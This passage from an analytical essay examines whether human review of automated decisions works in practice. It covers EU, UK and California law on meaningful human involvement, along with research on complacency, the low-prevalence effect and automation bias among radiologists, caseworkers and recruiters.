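| An officer studies each file and makes her own decision | Constitutive | Does not apply | Could be effective, if she can also spot faults in the system |

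The clerk in the third row makes it hard to match each law neatly with one role. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as constitutive "however routine", so by their definition she is in the loop, but under the guidelines her sign-off does not count as human involvement. These views are compatible because Baum and Laux offer their categories as descriptions and say that occupying the right position is usually necessary but not sufficient for meeting a legal standard. When regulators and courts apply Article 22, then, they consider the quality of a person's involvement as well as its existence, which makes the two laws closer than their wording suggests.

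They still differ in what follows from poor review. Under Article 22, a decision counts as solely automated if its human review is worthless, but the bank may be able to justify the decision with the customer's consent. Under the AI Act, a bank that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, whatever its customers have agreed to.

The officer in the last row decides individual cases and is also supposed to notice patterns, for example if the software has begun to mark down everyone from one part of town. Baum and Laux warn that giving one person both jobs creates a problem that designers have to address. Part of the difficulty is that a person may form her judgement independently of the system or through it. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and weighs the patient's history herself, alongside the software's flags, can disagree with the software for reasons of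 her own. An officer who learns about applicants mainly through the score has far fewer grounds for disagreeing with it.

The laws' rules on automated decisions can also apply to some applicants for a job and not to others. The supermarket chain's recruiter read the top of a ranking of 400 applicants and invited 20, so a human was clearly involved in choosing those 20. Nobody read the other 380 applications. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the software arguably rejected those people by itself, and Article 22 would protect them even though the chain can truthfully say that a human makes its hiring decisions.

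### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments to EU data law (European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The Commission wanted to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, in place of a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts. At present, a customer can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because a loan officer could have made the decision. Under the proposal, that would no longer matter. The fact that a person could decide "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing", in the words of a recital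 reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). (The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, here the bank.)

This would weaken the incentive to hire a clerk who approves decisions without reading the files, since the bank could automate openly and let customers ask for a person afterwards. A customer whose file nobody was going to read might be better off. But the change would also make it easier for the bank to remove officers who do read files. Customers whose mistaken refusals those officers would have corrected would then have to notice the mistake themselves and complain. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, described the proposal as an attempt to weaken the article's structure.

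The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the idea. According to EDRi, the draft that Cyprus circulated as the Council's chair in February 2026 deleted both the amendment to Article 22 and the recital explaining it. A version of the recital returned in the Council's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026). It now opened with the individual's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, a change that Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. But the recital appears to have kept the Commission's point about contracts. Recitals don't create rules, but courts use them to interpret rules, so this one could widen the contract exception even if Article 22 stayed the same.

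The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists no change to Article 22, which suggests but doesn't prove that the Council left the article alone. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). For now, the original Article 22 remains in force.

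A less conspicuous part of the package, on people's requests for their own data, could matter just as much for exposing nominal review. People outside a company rarely know what its reviewers do, and they often find out through these requests. The Uber fine is an example. Reuters reports that a Swiss group helped French drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions affecting them, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The Council's position would let organisations treat a request as excessive if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm (Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026)). That example is narrow, but 170 drivers with the same complaint will naturally send similar requests, and a company might try to argue that these are abusive. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's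 original proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, will give platform workers additional protection. It provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support (Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). Because the duty covers decisions that a system only supports, a platform cannot avoid it by having someone approve the software's recommendation. The directive also requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. That rules out what the Dutch authority says Uber did, although a court may have to decide whether someone who approves 200 suspensions in an hour has "taken"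 those decisions.

### Definitions in the UK and California

UK legislation explicitly makes the quality of human involvement part of the legal test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful.

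The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers must actively check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the system. They should weigh and interpret its recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take additional factors into account. To take additional factors into account, a loan officer has to do more than reread the numbers that the software has already used. She might know, for instance, that an applicant's income fell last year because he was on parental leave, and that he has since gone back to work.

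The UK Act also now generally permits significant automated decisions without meaningful human involvement, so long as the organisation tells people about them and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A British bank therefore gains less from pretending that a clerk decides, because it no longer needs a special exception to let software decide. It still has some incentive to pretend, because handling objections costs money.

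California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business that uses this technology must notify people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

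An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* human decisions. The agency dropped this, which made human involvement more valuable to businesses. The rules now don't apply to a decision if its reviewer meets the definition.

The California definition is clearer than the European guidelines and easier to audit. An inspector can test whether a loan officer understands a score, check which documents she opened, and ask whether she needs her manager's permission to override the score. But the definition tests whether she is meaningfully involved, not whether her involvement is effective. A careful officer who approves every wrong refusal still counts as a human decision-maker, so the applicants have no right to opt out.

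## Why people miss errors when they monitor automation

A loan officer may still miss the one application the software wrongly refused, even if the law requires her to read every file and gives her full authority to overrule the software. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, but mostly with flight simulators and on-screen control tasks, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to someone reviewing files at a desk.

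### How monitoring breaks down

People who monitor automation become complacent when their attention shifts to other tasks. For example, if a system's recommendations on unemployment claims keep turning out to be right and other work is waiting, a caseworker soon opens the wage records only when something looks odd. This is understandable, because an hour on the phone to claimants usually achieves more than an hour spent checking a system that is nearly always right.

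Her knowledge of the work then goes out of date. When she assessed claims herself, she would have noticed within days that a large employer had changed its payroll software and that its wage records now had gaps. She no longer sees enough raw records to notice. Sometimes the automation also hides the change. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control close to the surface of the Pacific.

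She also stops expecting errors. After several hundred sound recommendations, she sees a gap in someone's income record as more evidence of fraud and doesn't consider that a file might be missing. Finally, her skills fade, as Bainbridge warned, so she might misjudge the gap even if she stopped to think about it.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. A caseworker who has lost practice finds checking slower and harder, which gives her another reason not to do it. Her job most resembles the role Kaber and Endsley call "passive information processor", in which a person observes what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. They argue that people in this role often perform poorly when they have to intervene, because they were not involved in the work beforehand.

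People can also come to treat the absence of a warning as a substitute for checking. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off at Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly. They relied on an automatic system to warn them and did not check the settings themselves, but the system failed.

### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

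For some participants, an automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. People seem to watch a machine less closely when it behaves consistently.

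The most useful result for employers came from a condition in which participants only had to watch for malfunctions. They caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So the people who missed failures could have seen them but were attending to the steering and the fuel. This is a little more hopeful than Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour, though the sessions lasted only half an hour.

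In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on how partial automation affects drivers as mixed. Some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on.

A person can watch the right screen and still not know what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's reasoning, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from solving a problem to watching a program solve it. If they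 are right, telling the caseworker to pay attention will have limited effect, because someone can attend closely to a finished recommendation without thinking the claim through.

Kaber and Endsley tried to find a division of labour that keeps people involved. Thirty students played a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control returned to the player three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the game and asked players what was happening and what would happen next.

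Players dealt with the most boxes when the computer only carried out choices they had made themselves, and with fewer when it also helped them think up strategies. But they missed more boxes in the fully manual game than at any other level of automation, so the experiment does not support leaving people to do everything alone.

Individual experiments like these are small and don't always agree, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical of this line of research, call the selection criteria reasonable. Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked these degrees from lowest to highest and calculated their rank correlation with each outcome. A correlation of +1 means that people always did better with more automation, and −1 means that they always did worse.

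More automation improved performance while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 studies). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34, from 9 studies). They also tended to have less situation awareness (−0.29, from 11 studies). Because the gains and losses occurred together, this suggests that a medium level of automation would not provide all the benefits without the drawbacks.

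The trade-off seemed steepest where a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That would be a reason to give the caseworker software that points out a mismatch between two wage records rather than software that recommends stopping the payments. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on just two experiments, judging by the results listed for each study.

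Onnasch and colleagues scored the studies' results by whether differences were statistically significant, so their correlations show the direction of an effect but not how much harm it does. The participants were students in all but four of the studies. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. If that is true of a nuclear control room, an experiment using a game with coloured boxes is a poor guide to how operators will perform there.

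### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A caseworker who misses half of a system's errors may be unable to recognise them, or she may notice something odd and decide it isn't worth flagging. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations.

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer's performance with two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that she flags. The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion and that she flags it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones, so she will make some mistakes wherever she sets the threshold.

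Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Her criterion, *c*, shows where she has put the threshold:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. If *d′* is 0, she flags right and wrong outputs equally often and might as well toss a coin. A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means that she flags readily. (This *c* has nothing to do with the share of corrected errors in the formula for whether oversight reduces errors.)

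Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong outputs (her hit rate, *H*) and 10% of right ones (her false-alarm rate, *F*). Then *z*(*H*) is 0.84 and *z*(*F*) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 2.1 and *c* is 0.22. Her office then buys a better system, errors become rare, and she grows less willing to flag. Her hit rate falls to 50% and her false-alarm rate to 1.7%. Now *z*(*H*) is 0 and *z*(*F*) is −2.12, so *d′* is still about 2.1, but *c* has risen to 1.06. She can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but she now misses half the errors instead of a fifth.

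She would also miss more errors if she stopped opening some files. Suppose she reads half of them as well as before and approves the rest unread. Both her rates halve, to 40% and 5%, and *d′* drops to 1.4. The table shows what would happen in each case with 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| The caseworker | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs flagged |
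|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags fairly readily | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Has become reluctant to flag | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 1.06 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Reads only half the files | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 | 8 | 12 | 49 |

The last two rows have similar hit rates but call for different remedies. A warning that the system can be wrong might make the reluctant caseworker flag more cases, so she would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The warning would not help the other caseworker, who skips half her files, unless it got her to open them. An employer who knows only how many errors got through cannot tell which problem a caseworker has. One who knows only the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, might wrongly conclude that the caseworker who skips files is the more careful of the two.

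Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found the same kind of change in laboratory experiments where people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. When weapons were rare, people missed a much larger share of them than when weapons were common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It happened mainly because people became less willing to report a weapon, rather than worse at recognising one.

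The caseworker has reason to be reluctant to flag recommendations. When she flagged readily, she made 102 mistakes in 1,000 claims, counting both misses and needless flags, and now she makes 27. She misses six more wrong recommendations but spares the office 81 pointless investigations. The change therefore makes things worse only if one miss does more harm than about 14 needless flags. It almost certainly does when the miss takes away someone's income and a needless flag takes up ten minutes of a colleague's time. But the claimant suffers the harm from a miss, while the caseworker has to deal with the extra work and irritated colleagues that needless flags bring.

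A more accurate system can leave claimants better off despite the low-prevalence effect, in which reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the old system got 200 claims in 1,000 wrong and the reviewer caught 80% of them, 40 wrong decisions went through. If the new system gets 20 wrong and she catches half, only ten go through, although she now corrects ten errors instead of 160. A regulator should be careful about assuming that a reviewer who caught most of the errors in an early trial will catch the same share once the developers have fixed the common ones.

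### Do skills fade?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for skill loss among experienced doctors. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Because of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare how the doctors performed without it before and after they had got used to it.

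The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the clinics introduced the software to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real effect could be large or fairly small.

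All the clinics introduced the software, so there was no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it, and other changes that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of the examinations in the study's second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been in more of a hurry, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which would have helped to show whether they were.

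The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjusting for age group and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

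Another result is hard to explain by dependence alone. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, compared with 28.4% before they had ever used it. After adjustment, this difference could have been due to chance. But if the doctors had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain why detection rates were lower both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse at working without it.

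It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues doubt that their abilities changed for unrelated reasons, because experienced people's skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is sensible, but it is also a reason to doubt deskilling. They also suggest that people who get used to support become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it, which fits three months better. An employer could probably reverse this failure of attention faster than a loss of skill.

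Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the Polish study's findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic. The Polish study is best treated as a reason to run a better one, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors work both with and without AI.

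### From the cockpit to the desk

The caseworker has a great advantage over a pilot because she can put a claim aside and build up a fresh picture of the case from the documents. The crew of the 747 had to work out what was happening while the plane was falling. The slow decisions after a failure that Endsley and Kiris measured therefore matter much less in an office, provided the employer allows enough time. A recruiter with 36 seconds per application is under time pressure similar to a pilot's.

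The failures also differ. Onnasch and colleagues studied what happens when automation breaks down completely and people have to take over. If the benefits system crashed, everyone in the office would know, and staff who had not assessed a claim by hand for years would presumably struggle, as the meta-analysis suggests. But the caseworker usually faces a wrong recommendation that looks exactly like a right one. She has to suspect it without any alert, and the −0.34 is little help in predicting whether she will.

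The results on divided attention could suggest that people reviewing AI outputs will do well or badly. A reviewer who does nothing else resembles the participants who only had to watch for malfunctions, and they did very well. But few office jobs consist only of reviewing, and even a full-time reviewer has to stay attentive for much longer than half an hour. The low-prevalence effect probably carries over best to office work, because it doesn't depend on speed or on controlling a machine. It requires only a long run of cases in which nearly all the outputs are right, which a good system will produce.

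The caseworker may have less chance to learn from missed errors than the players of Kaber and Endsley's game, who were penalised for every box that reached the centre. When she approves a wrong recommendation, the claimant may not understand what happened or may never appeal, and she then can't tell the wrong approval from a right one. Her job is more like colonoscopy than flying, since the doctor examines one case at a time and may never hear about a growth he overlooked.

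If a reviewer flags a sound recommendation, a colleague investigates, finds nothing wrong and tells her so. Over a few years she might receive hundreds of these corrections but hear about very few of the errors she let through, so she would reasonably conclude that she flags too much. Experience could therefore teach her to miss more errors unless someone tells her about her past mistakes. One way to do this is to plant known errors in her workload and show her afterwards which ones she approved.

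## Why people follow wrong recommendations

A caseworker who opens every file can still show automation bias and approve a recommendation that the documents contradict. Poor monitoring doesn't explain this mistake, because she looked at the documents. She might well have decided correctly if she had seen them without the recommendation.

### Two ways a recommendation can mislead

A recommendation can replace a person's own search for evidence. If the software says a claim is fraudulent, the caseworker may not bother to call the employer, because the question seems settled. A recommendation can also change how she reads the evidence she already has. An unsigned letter from the employer might look like a mistake in an ordinary file but like a forgery in one the software has flagged.

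The psychologists Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information" and less likely to "process all available information". *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in medicine, quotes this passage.

There is some direct evidence that people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that recorded where radiologists looked on breast X-rays. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the radiologists looked at the cancer less often and for less time. The median share of cancers they found dropped from 71% to 39%. These results would be expected if the radiologists relied on the AI instead of searching for themselves, but the recordings would look similar if they glanced at a spot and decided it was harmless.

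*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes an older mammography study in which doctors looking at ambiguous images took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance and did not call the patient back.

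Sometimes people read the evidence correctly and still follow a wrong recommendation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and then decided on the patient's care. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's care to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A warning to look harder at the image would not have helped in these cases, because the trainees had already read it correctly.

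### When following the machine is reasonable

Suppose an algorithm is right about 90% of claims, a caseworker working alone is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 claims, they disagree about 260. The algorithm is right in 180 of those and the caseworker in 80. If she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the algorithm every time, because it is right in 69% of disagreements.

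But then she approves all 100 of the algorithm's mistakes, including the 80 cases in which her own view was right. If she always followed her own view instead, she would correct those 80 mistakes but overturn 180 right decisions. An overseer who sensibly tries to make as few errors as possible may therefore behave exactly like one who approves everything without checking.

A caseworker who reviews an algorithm's fraud flags is useful only if she can tell when to overrule the algorithm. For example, she may have a payslip that the algorithm never processed, which makes her almost certain that the claimant is honest. Following the algorithm in that case is clearly a mistake, but it may not be one when the file is ambiguous and she has only a hunch that the algorithm is wrong. Experiments that count how often people accept wrong advice tend to mix these two cases, so their results can make people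 look more irrational than they are.

It is also generous to assume that the caseworker's judgment is independent of the algorithm's. If a missing wage record misleads them both, their agreement adds very little evidence because it rests on the same faulty record, but it will probably feel to her like confirmation.

### Experiments with doctors

Some of the clearest experiments are in medicine because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

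| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Wrong suggestions corrected, out of 12 | Right suggestions spoiled, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The last two columns apply the reported percentages to the 40 mammograms. The supposed AI would have got 28 right by itself. The inexperienced radiologists got about 25 right with its help, so they made the results worse. Only the very experienced group improved on the AI, by only about half a mammogram.

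Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. In a real clinic, this mistake could lead to unnecessary tests.

The figures don't transfer directly to clinics. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment used no real AI, only suggestions that the radiologists believed came from one. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. Some of them might have got the hard ones wrong anyway. A good clinical system would also make fewer errors than the 30% here, so the low-prevalence effect could lead radiologists to miss an even larger share of them.

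*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that did not exist. Inexperienced radiologists judged these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

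The scans were the same, so this is good evidence that false marks changed the inexperienced readers' judgement. The evidence that experience protects people is weaker, because each group's 30 readings came from only a few radiologists. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

In a randomised crossover trial, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to diagnose 200 knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with the AI.

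The 45.5% is the share of clinicians' errors while using the AI that came from following its wrong suggestions, not the share of its wrong suggestions that they followed. If they made 20 errors, about nine came from following the AI. It may also have prevented more than nine others, in which case patients were better off. The percentage can rise as an AI improves. If good advice prevented every mistake that clinicians would have made by themselves, all the remaining errors would come from following the AI, even if there were only two.

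### When the AI gets worse

An overseer also needs to notice when a good system deteriorates. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

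Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so. This is a serious problem for oversight, because someone who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to stop the system or report it.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. If the AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, physicians who were right 58% of the time must have rejected its answer at least that often, so they were not following it blindly. They also no longer had correct suggestions to help them, so their accuracy would probably have dropped even if they had ignored every wrong one. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, which may have made the task harder.

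Some of the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, but this didn't improve performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. People often propose judging first as a remedy for automation bias, and it should at least stop a recommendation from replacing the search for evidence.

The study had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap may be partly due to chance, and it is too early to conclude that judging first does harm. But it might not help, because a physician whose diagnosis differs from the AI's still has to decide which one to believe.

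Neely notes that the study is limited because the physicians practised a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of them were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline. A benefits algorithm might lose a percentage point of accuracy each month as employers change their payroll software, without a sudden drop for caseworkers to notice.

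Experiments that record people's answers before and after AI advice can measure both the benefit and the harm of that advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports one in which participants interpreted X-ray images, received AI feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

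If those effects didn't depend on the AI's accuracy, the feedback would help participants on average as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or about 42% for students. So people can be vulnerable to wrong advice and still gain a lot from using the system. That is a good reason to give them the AI, but it doesn't show whether the AI's results would be worse without them.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

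People may follow an algorithm more readily when its prediction matches a stereotype. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes this as "selective adherence", and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) discuss it alongside automation bias in a paper on public-sector decisions. For example, a caseworker would show selective adherence if she questioned a fraud alert about a retired teacher but approved an identical one about a young immigrant.

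An employer could easily miss this. The caseworker does reject some recommendations, so her override rate might look reasonable, and a study of how often she follows the algorithm on average might find nothing unusual. To notice it, the employer would have to compare how she responds to similar recommendations about different people.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received money from a lender, tripled it through an investment, and chose how much to return.

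The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay generously. A "fair" version used the applicant's age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between pairs of applicants. Each made 12 choices, either alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. They earned more if the applicants they picked had done well. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

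The professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Most would have earned more by always following their AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

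The AI still affected whom professionals chose. Professionals working alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality, and professionals using the generic AI discriminated against Italians.

An algorithm can pass on its bias to people who mostly seem unimpressed by it. If its advice always leans the same way, following it only slightly more than half the time would still tilt the results over hundreds of decisions. An auditor who saw professionals reject the AI's choice 45% of the time might conclude that they were reviewing it vigorously. They were certainly exercising independent judgement, but their rejections didn't target the AI's discriminatory choices.

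The evidence on selective adherence here is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they liked, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But their preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with no AI, so neither AI seems to have strengthened or restrained their prejudices.

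The experiment was somewhat unfair to the overseers, because they saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic AI used and so could not discover information it lacked. In practice, a recruiter can call a former employer or ask about a gap in a CV. In follow-up interviews, the professionals said their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little opportunity to do.

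The experiment also had no condition in which the AI decided alone. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research, says that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the claim that oversight is not enough. But the professionals rejected so much of the generic AI's advice that there was probably less discrimination than if it had decided alone. For the same reason, decisions made with the fair AI were probably less fair than if it had decided alone.

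The interviews, with 13 participants, also suggest why a recruiter who notices discrimination might let it pass. Participants generally saw their job as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### When people reject good advice

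Other evidence also suggests that people don't simply do what a computer tells them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* says that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and that experience may make them more resistant. If so, the experienced doctors who are best at rejecting wrong recommendations may also ignore correct ones.

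Some reviewers catch most of the errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians still did much better than the radiologists who rated mammograms.

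An article in The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The results may differ because a child welfare expert knows things about a family that the algorithm doesn't, while a participant in an experiment may have no information beyond what the algorithm has.

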